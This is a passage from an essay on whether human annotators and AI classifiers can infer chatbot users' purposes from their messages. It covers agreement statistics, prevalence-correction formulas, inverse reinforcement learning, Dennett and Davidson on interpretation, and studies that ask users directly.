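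However, those criteria rely on the same kind of guess that the survey was supposed to check. The researchers expected anyone searching for "eBay" to have a commercial interest. Someone might well want to buy something, but he could also be reading about the company for a school project. If the researchers threw out his answer as implausible, they would have replaced a correct label with the obvious one. The answers from people who typed "facebook.com" are harder to defend.

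The survey also included 75 queries that more than one person had entered, and in most cases those people chose different types. Careless answers probably explain some of the disagreement, but people can also use the same query for different reasons, just as an applicant and a novelist can both ask for a more formal paragraph. Even if everyone had answered correctly, an outsider who gave each query a single label would still have been wrong about some of them.

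Searchers' mistakes, as well as assessors', can lower the kappas in the study by Verberne and colleagues, so the assessors' labels may be somewhat more valid than the low kappas suggest. However, these searchers were probably more careful than people clicking through a survey on a portal, because they had volunteered and the form began with three reference queries to help them understand it.

Lewandowski and colleagues end by asking what an automatic classifier's 80% match with human labels proves if those labels are doubtful.

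### OpenAI's classifiers and their annotators

Chatterji and colleagues report this kind of match for ChatGPT. They compared most of their classifiers with the most common label three annotators gave each of 149 WildChat messages, with a senior annotator breaking any ties.

| Label | Annotators with each other | Classifier with most common label | 95% interval for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
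| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Topic, in broad groups | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Interaction quality | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

For work activities, the kappa between annotators on 100 messages was 0.37 in the paper's table and 0.27 in its text. With only two annotators, the classifier could not be compared with a most common label.

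In the first three rows, the classifier agrees better with the annotators' joint answer than the annotators agree with one another. Averaging alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the classifier understands users better than people do. Suppose that every message has an obvious reading, and that half of the obvious readings are "work". Each annotator chooses the obvious reading 90% of the time and errs at random otherwise. The classifier chooses it 94% of the time.

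Suppose annotators choose between two labels, and each independently picks the obvious reading 90% of the time. Two annotators agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of messages. The majority label of three annotators matches the obvious reading 97% of the time, because the other two outvote a single slip, and the classifier agrees with that majority on 92% of messages. These figures would be the same whether or not the obvious reading was what the user had in mind.

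| Invented comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 82% | 0.64 |
| Classifier with the majority of three | 92% | 0.83 |
| Classifier with users, if the obvious reading is always right | 94% | 0.88 |
| Classifier with users, if the obvious reading is right 70% of the time | 68% | 0.35 |

The first two rows come very close to OpenAI's results for work. They would be the same whether the classifier's kappa with actual users was 0.88 or 0.35, so we can't use OpenAI's test to distinguish the two cases. Another of the team's figures fits this explanation. Counting the classifier as a fourth annotator raised overall agreement on work only from 0.66 to 0.68, so the classifier behaves much like one more annotator who slips a little less often.

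The annotators' labels weren't independent of a model's guess about the user's intent. Because the conversation before a message could be very long, the annotators received the user's final message, without the chatbot's reply, and a model's one-sentence summary. The model was instructed to write a "precis of the user intent" in at most 25 words. One example in its prompt was "User is rewriting email to neighbors about plumbing to be more friendly".

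An annotator labeling the message "make this paragraph more formal" might therefore also have read a summary like "User is polishing a job application letter". That summary is enough to choose the label "work", and all three annotators would have seen it. If the user was really a novelist, all three would probably have made the same mistake, and so would a classifier that read the conversation the same way as the model that wrote the summary. The summary could raise agreement both among the annotators and between them and the classifier. The team could measure this effect by giving some annotators the full earlier messages instead of the summary.

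The team also chose its prompts and models using a separate set of 46 messages, which is good practice because it kept the 149 test messages out of the choice. But the team chose the version that best matched the annotators, so reproducing any habit the annotators shared would have improved a version's chances of being chosen.

Chatterji and colleagues use the test to defend one of their main findings. Because the classifier chose Doing slightly more often than the annotators did, they consider it unlikely that misclassification explains the large share of Asking. This is a fair reply to the objection that the classifier misapplies the definitions, but it doesn't address mistakes the annotators may have shared with the classifier, such as counting an applicant who wanted a sentence to paste into his letter as someone seeking advice. Such mistakes may be fairly rare for Asking and Doing, because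 the wording usually shows what the user is requesting. The label for work has the highest kappa in the table, even though it depends on facts about the user that are often missing from the text.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

The interaction-quality classifier estimates whether the user was satisfied and returns Good, Bad or Unknown. It agreed poorly with the annotators, who also agreed poorly with one another, even though they could see the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues still kept the classifier, arguing that the low kappas mostly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction "from text alone".

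For this label the team had evidence from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. They found about 60,000 replies that had both a rating and a later message for the classifier to judge. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to choose Good as Bad, but after a thumbs-down it was about equally likely to choose either.

The classifier therefore picks up something about satisfaction that barely showed up in the comparison with annotators, but it isn't good at finding unhappy users. Thumbs-up ratings made up 86% of the total, so 100 rated replies with a definite label would include about 86 with a thumbs-up and 14 with a thumbs-down. The classifier would call about eight of the 86 Bad, along with seven of the 14, so fewer than half of the replies it called Bad would have a thumbs-down. The true proportion is probably lower, because a disproportionate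 number of the thumbs-down ratings had the label Unknown. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

ChatGPT has no button for users to report their purpose. The three labels with higher kappas have not been checked against user feedback, so we can't tell whether users would confirm them more often than the satisfaction labels.

Other recent studies also measure whether readers agree, but not whether they are right. *Asking Grok* (2026) sorts the prompts people give the chatbot Grok in social media conversations into nine intents, including verification, debate and humour. Two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.67 for intent and 0.56 for topic. Someone who types "is this true?" under a stranger's post may want to know, or may already know and want to embarrass the stranger. Two assistants who always label that question "verification" will agree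 every time, even when the person's purpose was to embarrass.

*The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains 16,851 messages that students on an artificial intelligence course sent to a chatbot while doing their assignments. On the broad labels, annotators agreed with each other at 0.578 and with a language model at 0.582, so the model could stand in for an annotator. But this check compares only the annotators and the model, even though the students would have been much easier to ask what they wanted than WildChat's anonymous users. The kappas in the study of donated ChatGPT histories from four countries also measure agreement between readers, in this case a model and one of the researchers.

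### Chatbot studies that asked users

Two studies from 2024 collected statements from chatbot users, but neither repeated the 605-query test with chatbot prompts. Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues came closer in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024). They paid people recruited through Prolific to write prompts. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 assigned each prompt to one of 24 intents, such as "Factual Queries" or "Decision Support", and the participant then confirmed the label or chose another. Participants judged GPT-3.5's label correct for 75% of prompts and GPT-4's for 90%.

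These participants judged their own prompts, which is the right comparison. But they were paid to write those prompts as continuations of ten dialogues the researchers supplied. A participant given a dialogue about holidays might ask for the best month to visit Peru with no intention of going. "Factual Queries" would describe her request correctly, but her purpose would be to finish the study. The researchers excluded three people who sent blank messages or asked things like "Is that true?" throughout.

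Participants also saw the model's label before giving their own view. Accepting a plausible label is easier than searching through 23 other categories, so both figures are probably too high. Still, participants rejected a quarter of GPT-3.5's labels and only a tenth of GPT-4's, which suggests that they could tell a good label from a bad one. The results would be easier to trust if Bodonhelyi and colleagues had asked participants for their own label first.

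Both models had trouble with "Learning Support", possibly because a question someone asks to help them study looks like any other request for a fact or explanation. The category was also rare in the data, so it is a weak basis for conclusions.

*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 411 responses to a survey about what people use language models for. Respondents ticked the kinds of use they had ever tried, such as "Text Assistant" or "Leisure", so their answers don't refer to any particular conversation. To check the categories, three annotators labelled 50 conversations that other people had shared online. They labelled ten separately and discussed them, labelled 20 together, then labelled the other 20 separately before reaching a consensus.

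Discussion of this sort is a sensible way to improve a set of categories, but it also makes annotators judge more alike, so their later agreement is partly a result of the discussion. Wang and colleagues take some reassurance from finding that no respondent named a valid use outside their list. That is evidence that the list is complete, but not that anyone can tell from a conversation which category applies.

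The experiment by Wittig and colleagues provides a rougher comparison. Computer science students declared an intention before each conversation, and in 35 of the 135 conversations, the researchers' label for the first prompt differed from that intention, though these mismatches mostly concern requests.

### Whether longer texts solve the problem

Defenders of labels for chatbot conversations can reply that search queries are an unfair comparison because they contain so little text. Sappelli and colleagues mention a Microsoft collection of 12 million queries, 70% of which were one or two words long. A chatbot user may write several sentences, paste in a document, explain what was wrong with the first answer and mention a deadline. Assessors who could not identify a searcher's purpose from the query "photosynthesis" might identify a user's purpose correctly from a page of conversation.

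This reply is convincing for requests. A search engine can return both articles and pictures for one query and let the searcher pick, so someone who wants a picture has little reason to say so. To get a useful answer from a chatbot, the user has to say whether they want an explanation or a diagram, so the message would contain some of the information that the 33 image queries lacked.

The reply is less convincing for purposes, since a chatbot can usually do what a user asks without knowing why. "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms" is several times as long as "photosynthesis", but either a biology teacher or her pupil could have written it. Among the 605 queries, length was a poor guide even to how specific a searcher's need was. More than half of the queries that searchers marked as highly specific had only one or two words. Few of those queries were long, so this is weak evidence about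 a page of text.

Longer texts could also improve reliability more than validity. Annotators who see only "make this paragraph more formal" would probably guess, and their guesses would differ. Once they can see a covering letter, most of them will agree that the user is applying for a job. They will be right more often, because most covering letters do come from applicants. But they will also all be wrong about the novelist, whereas before at least one of them might have guessed correctly.

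A fair test would apply Verberne and colleagues' design to ordinary chatbot conversations. Users would label their own recent conversations with the classifier's categories before seeing anyone else's labels. Annotators and the classifier would label the same conversations separately, without a model's summary. Researchers could then report how well the annotators agree with one another, and how well the annotators and the classifier each agree with the users. People can misreport their own purposes, as the T-Online survey suggests, so some users should label the same conversations again a few days later. If their two sets of labels often differ, researchers can't expect any reader to match them closely.

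To test whether seeing more of the conversation helps, the researchers would give some annotators only one message, others that message and the ones before it, and others the whole conversation. They should report requests and purposes separately, because good results for one could hide bad results for the other. The number of conversations matters too. With 149 messages, OpenAI's intervals are about 0.2 wide. A test of that size would probably detect a gap as large as the search study's gap for time, where kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.14, but could easily miss one like its gap for topic, where kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

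If the defenders are right, annotators who read more text will agree more with the users, until they agree with them about as much as with one another. If reading more only makes the annotators agree more with one another, the extra text has made them more confident but not more accurate.

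## When the text can settle the purpose

Comparing labels with users' own answers would show how accurately today's annotators and classifiers infer purpose. Any reader's accuracy is limited, though, because people with different purposes sometimes send the same words, and a reader who has only those words can't tell them apart.

In an invented example, 100 people open a conversation by typing "explain photosynthesis". Fifty are doing coursework, 30 are curious and 20 are preparing to teach. A reader who labels every message "coursework" is right 50% of the time, and nobody can expect to do better on this message. Picking labels at random in the right proportions, for example, would be right 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 38% of the time on average.

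### The highest possible accuracy

For a whole collection of messages, the limit is an average over the different texts:

highest accuracy = Σₓ *P*(*x*) × max *P*(*y* | *x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of messages with the text *x*, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the share of those messages whose senders had the purpose *y*. For each text, "max" is the share of the most common purpose. The Bayes classifier always chooses the most likely category, which *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) describes as minimising error and therefore maximising accuracy.

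Suppose a collection contains only three texts:

| Text | Share of messages | Likeliest purpose | How often it is right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "explain photosynthesis" | 50% | Coursework | 50% | 25% |
| "explain photosynthesis, I have a test on Friday" | 30% | Coursework | 95% | 28.5% |
| "explain photosynthesis for my Year 8 class" | 20% | Teaching | 90% | 18% |
| **Highest accuracy** | | | | **71.5%** |

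A larger model or a panel of experts faces the same limit on accuracy. Two readers who both reached that limit would agree on every message, but more than a quarter of their labels would be wrong.

Extra information can raise the limit on accuracy but never lower it, since an ideal reader could ignore anything unhelpful. It can still mislead real readers. Broader categories also raise the limit. If the only choices are "work" and "not work", a reader can correctly classify 80% of the people who typed "explain photosynthesis", but only by wrongly labeling every teacher "not work".

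The limit also depends on who is using the chatbot. During the school holidays, the same words might come from curious people half the time, which would make "curiosity" the best label. Nobody can calculate the limit for real ChatGPT traffic, because nobody knows the mix of purposes behind each text. Most long messages occur only once, so researchers would have to estimate that mix from similar messages.

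### Right totals from uncertain labels

People who publish usage figures usually want totals, and they can sometimes get those right without knowing what each user wanted. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) sets out a research challenge on estimating such totals, a task it calls quantification. In its example, analysts studying the mood of tweets usually want to know what share are positive and don't care about any particular tweet.

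Labeling each item and counting the labels, which researchers call "classify and count", can fail badly even when every label is the best available guess. The table shows the result for 1,000 copies of "explain photosynthesis".

| | Coursework | Curiosity | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual purposes | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Counting the likeliest label | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding up the probabilities | 500 | 300 | 200 |

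In the last row, the classifier gives each message a probability of 0.5 for coursework, 0.3 for curiosity and 0.2 for teaching. Adding up these probabilities over 1,000 messages gives the correct total for each purpose, although the classifier can't identify which messages came from teachers.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the messages given a 30% chance of curiosity come from curious people. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) models miscalibration as a constant, *b*, added to the log-odds of each probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so if *b* is 0.5, the probability becomes 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.5), or about 0.62, and the estimated coursework share is 62%. A larger sample wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 50%.

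Nobody could tell from the words "explain photosynthesis" that half of the senders were doing coursework. Someone had to find that out, for example by asking some of them. If a team calibrated its classifier against annotators who had all chosen "coursework", adding up the probabilities would again give an estimate of 100% coursework. Researchers who reuse OpenAI's prompts get only labels, so they have no probabilities to add up.

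### Correcting a total for known errors

A researcher who has only single labels can still correct a total if she knows how often the classifier is wrong. In the four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the model labelled about a fifth of conversations as Expressing by the end of the period. Its precision for that label was 0.35 and its recall was 0.78. For every 1,000 conversations:

1. The model labels 200 as Expressing.
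2. Of these, 35%, or 70, are correct.
3. Those 70 are only 78% of the real Expressing conversations, because the model misses the rest.
4. The real number is therefore 70 / 0.78, or about 90.

As a formula:

true share = reported share × precision / recall = 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

"True" here means what the researcher who checked the labels would have said, so if that researcher misread what users were doing, the 9% contains the same mistakes. The test was also small, so the precision is uncertain. If it were really 0.25, the estimate would be about 6%, and if it were 0.45, about 12%.

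The formula also assumes that precision and recall were the same in the test as in the conversations behind the 20%. That is doubtful for precision, which depends on how common the category is, as in the comparison of WildChat with Bing Copilot. In the calculation above, about 910 of the 1,000 conversations weren't Expressing, and the model wrongly labelled 130 of them, a false-positive rate of 14%. The next table keeps that rate and the recall fixed but varies the true share.

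| Per 1,000 conversations | 2% Expressing | 9% Expressing | 30% Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled Expressing | 16 | 70 | 234 |
| Wrongly labelled Expressing | 140 | 130 | 100 |
| Precision | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Reported share | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| Share "corrected" with a precision of 0.35 | 7% | 9% | 15% |

A researcher who took the precision of 0.35 to a group in which 30% of conversations were Expressing would report half the true share.

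She could avoid this by using the false-positive rate in place of precision:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the last column, this gives (0.334 − 0.143) / (0.78 − 0.143), or 30%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls the method "adjusted classify and count" and considers it arguably the simplest correction. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019) traces it to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. In that paper's experiments, the method did about as well as two more elaborate ones in one case, but didn't reliably recover the true share in another.

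The method assumes that the two groups differ only in how common each category is, as *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) states. Expressing conversations must look the same in both groups, and so must all the others. Researchers call this prior probability shift. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the chance that a given text belongs to a category stays the same. If a viral video about plants makes more people of every kind ask about photosynthesis, the old probabilities may still be right, but they won't be if the schools close.

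The four-country figures suggest that error rates changed during the study. A model that wrongly labels 14% of other conversations as Expressing would report a share of at least 14% even if nobody expressed anything, but the reported share began at a few percent. If 14% is roughly right for the end of the period, the model must have made far fewer of these mistakes at the beginning, perhaps because people disclosed less when they asked questions. In that case, some of the reported growth in Expressing came from increased mislabelling, and applying the same correction to the whole period wouldn't fix the trend.

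Neither formula helps when the messages are identical. If a classifier labels every copy of "explain photosynthesis" as coursework, its recall is 1 because it finds all the pupils, but its false-positive rate is also 1 because it mislabels everybody else. The adjusted formula then gives 0 / 0. Correcting a total by the false-positive rate works only if the classifier can tell the groups apart at least some of the time.

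### When a message is enough

A text settles the user's purpose when nearly everyone who would send it has the same purpose. The first three conditions in this table make that more likely, and the other four make it less likely or impossible. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The user states the purpose | "I'm teaching Year 8 tomorrow. Explain photosynthesis in five sentences I can read out." | She is preparing a lesson |
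| The request has one common use | "Write an out-of-office message for next week." | The user will set it as an automatic reply |
| A follow-up reveals the use | "My teacher says I left out chlorophyll. Can you add it?" | The first request was probably for coursework |
| People with different purposes use identical wording | "explain photosynthesis" | Only which purpose is likeliest |
| The use happens outside the chat | "Write 20 general knowledge questions." | Nothing about whether they are for a pub quiz or a long car journey |
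| The user conceals the purpose | "I'm a teacher and I need the answers to this worksheet", typed by a pupil | The wrong purpose, if the reader believes him |
| The user has no settled purpose | "Tell me something about Portugal", typed by someone who might go there one day | Nothing, because there is no definite purpose to find |

Even when the text settles the immediate purpose, it may leave the reason behind it open. An out-of-office message is plainly for automatic replies, but the user could be going on holiday, to a conference or into hospital.

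Stated purposes are useful only if few people misstate them. Suppose 20 teachers and 50 pupils ask for the answers to a worksheet. All the teachers mention their job, and five pupils claim to be teachers. A reader who believes all these claims will be right about 20 of the 25 people. If 20 pupils claim to be teachers, she will be right only half the time. Pupils have more reason to lie if the chatbot gives answers to teachers but only hints to pupils.

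Users probably leave their purpose out more often than they conceal it. The searchers in the study by Verberne and colleagues omitted the word "image" because they didn't need it, not because they were hiding anything. Similarly, the person who wants 20 quiz questions has no need to mention the pub, because the chatbot can write them without knowing about it. Unless she comes back to say how the quiz went, the transcript will contain no evidence of how she used the questions.

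The person asking about Portugal presents a different problem, because they may not have a purpose as specific as the available labels. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that language often makes people state wants that are more specific than the ones they have. For example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer wanted beans, but no particular number of them. Having to label the message about Portugal either "holiday planning" or "general knowledge" imposes the same kind of precision. The accuracy formula also fails here, because it assumes that every message has a correct label. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a related objection to theories that treat preferences as fixed, since people construct some preferences as they go along.

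### What behaviour reveals without assumptions

All of these examples assume that people ask for things that serve their purposes. For instance, they assume that someone who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis wants to understand it or to have the text. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation could establish that requests serve people's purposes, obvious as it seems.

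Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They represent a person's goals as a reward function, *R*, which gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those goals into behaviour, π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. Their argument goes as follows:

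1. Behaviour is the joint result of what a person wants and how she chooses.
2. An observer sees the behaviour but neither of its two causes. To simplify the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal. The proof takes one line: a planner can ignore the goal and produce the behaviour regardless.
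4. So behaviour alone rules out no goal.
5. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are as simple as any.
6. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they choose, and she can't get these from observation alone.

The fifth premise is the surprising one, because a preference for simplicity does answer this kind of objection to many other inferences. The table applies their examples to someone who types "explain photosynthesis".

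| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To understand photosynthesis | Fairly sensibly |
| Reversed | To avoid understanding photosynthesis | By doing what would sensibly achieve the opposite of her goal |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By typing these words whatever her goals are |
| Made to fit | To type exactly these words at this moment | By doing whatever is most rewarding right now |

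Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed explanation adds two minus signs to the ordinary one, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is barely longer. The last two explanations require little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

Their claim that the ordinary explanation is *more* complex than these is less certain, and they call it a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to include many details about her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much stronger. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language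 in which the ordinary explanation was the shortest. But the problem with the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one in any reasonable language.

Another message from the user who wrote "explain photosynthesis" might improve accuracy by revealing that she is a teacher, but more messages don't remove this obstacle, because the reversed explanation fits all of them equally well. Even her statement that she is a teacher is more behaviour, and to interpret it a reader has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth.

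The argument matters more when two plausible assumptions about how people choose lead to different labels than when one label is unlikely to be taken seriously, such as that people ask for explanations in order to avoid them. Suppose a classifier is used to label whether a student who types "write my essay on photosynthesis" wants to learn about the subject or just to hand in an essay. Suppose half of all students want to learn and half just want to hand something in, and 80% of the second group would send this message. The answer then depends on how many of the students who want to learn would send it.

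| Assumption about students who want to learn | Share who would send it | Chance that the sender just wants to hand in an essay |
|---|---|---|
| They usually choose a good way to learn | 10% | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89% |
| They often give in to the shortcut | 60% | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% |

If the second assumption is right, many of these students want to learn and are going about it badly, whereas if the first is right, most of them never wanted to learn. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* makes the general point that no simple definition separates a bias from a preference "unless it connects with human judgement".

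Researchers handle this by choosing a model of behaviour. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the usual choices include assuming that people act optimally or that they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they make random mistakes but make serious ones less often. Either model would be wrong about the second kind of student, because giving in to shortcuts isn't a random mistake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody will realistically eliminate such errors and ambiguities, except possibly in very narrow domains. The railway information desk in Perrault and Allen's program may have been narrow enough, but a general chatbot's domain isn't.

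### The reply from shared assumptions

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions not derived from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable choice.

In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In his example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose to him. Most people think they could find out which by seeing how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong argues that they would be relying on assumptions about how a person in love behaves. It is logically possible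 for Alice to want Bob and yet behave in every situation like someone who wants money, but then she wouldn't be recognisably human.

If this is right, annotators can label purposes because they resemble the users. Language models may be able to label them too, because they have learned from so much human writing. Armstrong draws a similar conclusion in a LessWrong post about clickbait, which he defines roughly as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers who label examples have to judge what other people really want. He thinks they may use their own assumptions, as long as they realise they are doing so.

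A commenter on the post about Alice objected that identifying the assumptions people use is no easier than identifying what they want. Armstrong agreed but thought neither task was hopeless. The objection is a bigger problem for someone trying to program the assumptions into a machine than for an annotator, who can use them without being able to list them.

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor probably also wants to pass biology. This gives a reader more to infer from, but it is still an assumption about how people's wants fit together, so it supports the reply without refuting the original argument.

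However, assumptions common in one group may not be shared by everyone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. An annotator in California may infer the purpose of an essay request more accurately when it comes from a pupil in San Diego than when it comes from Lagos.

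### What makes a label wrong

People naturally think of a purpose as a fact in the user's mind, which a reader either identifies or misses. Dennett calls the corresponding view of beliefs realism. On this view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. An observer may only be able to guess, but there is an answer inside the person. On the contrasting view, interpretationism, the question is more like asking whether someone has talent or style, and the answer depends partly on what the person asking is interested in.

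Dennett wants to combine the two. On his account, a person really has beliefs and desires, but an observer can detect them only by adopting what he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the person as rational, works out what she ought to believe and want in her position, and predicts that she will act accordingly. Reliable predictions are all it takes for her to have those beliefs and desires. But working out what she ought to believe and want requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply.

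The philosopher Donald Davidson also started from the interpreter. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he asked what it would take to understand a speaker without knowing anything about her language, by testing a theory of what she means against her behaviour and other evidence. He accepted that more than one interpretation could succeed, and this didn't trouble him. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) quotes his comparison with temperature, which nobody thinks is unreal just because the same air can be described as 32° Fahrenheit or 0° Celsius.

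Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ more than that. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree but sometimes predict different actions. Brown is right on some of those occasions and Jones on others, with no pattern that either could use to improve their theory. Dennett argues that there may then be nothing that makes one theory closer to the truth. Even an ally may not go this far. Bennett (1993) reports in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Dennett takes him to think that such descriptions can always be highly determinate.

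These views disagree about what counts as a labelling error, though less often than one might expect:

| Label | Purpose as a fact in the mind | Davidson | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coursework" for a teacher who uses the explanation in her lesson | Wrong, because she had the lesson in mind | Wrong, because it doesn't fit what she does and says | Wrong, because "teaching" predicts what she does next and "coursework" doesn't |
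| "Coursework" in one taxonomy and "learning" in another, for the same pupil | Both right, if both describe what he had in mind | Both right, like two temperature scales | Both right, if both predict what he does |
| "Career" for the shop assistant learning Python, who might retrain or might just enjoy it | Wrong, unless she had a career in mind | Wrong only if another label fits everything she says and does better | Possibly neither right nor wrong, if "hobby" predicts her behaviour equally well |

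In the first row, the annotators' label is an error on all three views, even if no reader of the transcript could have avoided it. Interpretationism treats purposes as a matter of interpretation, but it doesn't make a label correct whenever trained readers agree on it. Davidson's interpreter has to account for all the evidence, and Dennett's has to predict what the person does in general, so what the teacher does in her classroom can show that an interpretation of two words in a chat window was wrong.

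Realists and Dennett disagree mainly about people like the shop assistant. A realist will say that she either has a career in mind or doesn't, and that if she has no settled purpose, the right label is "none". On Dennett's view, if "career" and "hobby" predict her behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact to discover. Asking her might not settle it either. Dennett calls a person's freely given word "the very best of evidence" of what she wants, but adds that once people have declared a want, they acquire an interest in satisfying exactly that one. If a survey makes the shop assistant choose between "career" and "hobby", she may start looking at job advertisements because she ticked "career".

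## What evidence from outside the text adds

Most people have a settled purpose and could say what it was if researchers asked, although asking the shop assistant about her less settled plans might change them. The job applicant knows that her letter is going to a museum, and the novelist knows that hers is going into a chapter. Researchers can also look at when people wrote, what they did next, their whole chat history, or whether an employer pays for the account. They can use this evidence to label every conversation, or only to test a classifier's labels on a sample. Testing requires evidence from far fewer people, which matters because most of it is private.

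### Asking soon after the conversation

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that questions people during their ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation seems to concern one of nine topics, such as travel or job applications, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. BITE then compares the conversation with emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, a second pop-up shows the original exchange and asks whether the chatbot influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate the reply differently.

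Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 71 and rose in 8. Trust was the only one of five ratings to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Even if no ratings had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Five of the eight participants were students, and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. The study is good evidence that people will answer such questions during everyday use, but it can't show how often people in general change their minds.

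The pop-ups didn't ask about purpose, although a daily diary asked what participants had used a language model for. "What is this for?" would be easy to add to the pop-ups. What a user does with an answer can also help show their purpose. One participant, an estate agent, repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues, one of whom told her that the policy no longer applied. Someone checking her own rights could have asked ChatGPT the same thing, but the email is evidence that this participant used the answer at work.

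The pop-up shown just after the conversation would give better evidence of purpose, because the applicant still remembers what she wanted. If the museum has rejected her by the time she sees the other one two days later, she may say she was only practising. The later pop-up would still give better evidence of use, because by then she can report whether she sent the letter.

To find a classifier's mistakes, a larger study would need to question people about a random sample of conversations, not only those the classifier selected. BITE's instructions put coding, creative writing and general knowledge under "other", which doesn't trigger a pop-up, so the novelist would probably get one only if the classifier mistook her forged letter for a real application. In a separate test on 200 conversations from a public dataset, the model BITE uses chose the right topic 77% of the time.

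Repeated questions can also change how people use a chatbot. One participant said the study had made her more aware of her AI use, and another became more sceptical of flattering replies. Some participants also used chatbots on their phones, where the extension couldn't record anything.

### When the chatbot asks

A chatbot could itself ask users about their purpose, as Taylor's librarians did. If it asked "Is this for a job application?", the user's answer would be in the transcript, where a usage classifier could read it.

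Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether asking questions helps models find hidden goals. They generated 500 planning puzzles of five kinds, in which a robot might have to stack blocks or deliver packages. Each model received some of a simulated person's goals and the plan that person expected the robot to follow. The plan relied on false beliefs about the starting position. The model had to name all the goals. None of the models asked questions without being told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask, and a version of DeepSeek that had the full list of goals answered in place of a human.

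The table shows how often two of the models named every goal and added no others. The final question was worded the same with and without the answers.

| Puzzle | Gemma, no answers | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no answers | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
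| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Gemma improved greatly at stacking blocks, but Qwen got worse at four of the five kinds of puzzle. On the Rovers puzzles, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. DeepSeek's answers may partly explain this, since they sometimes mixed false statements with true ones. At other times they listed the goals, leaving the questioner little to infer.

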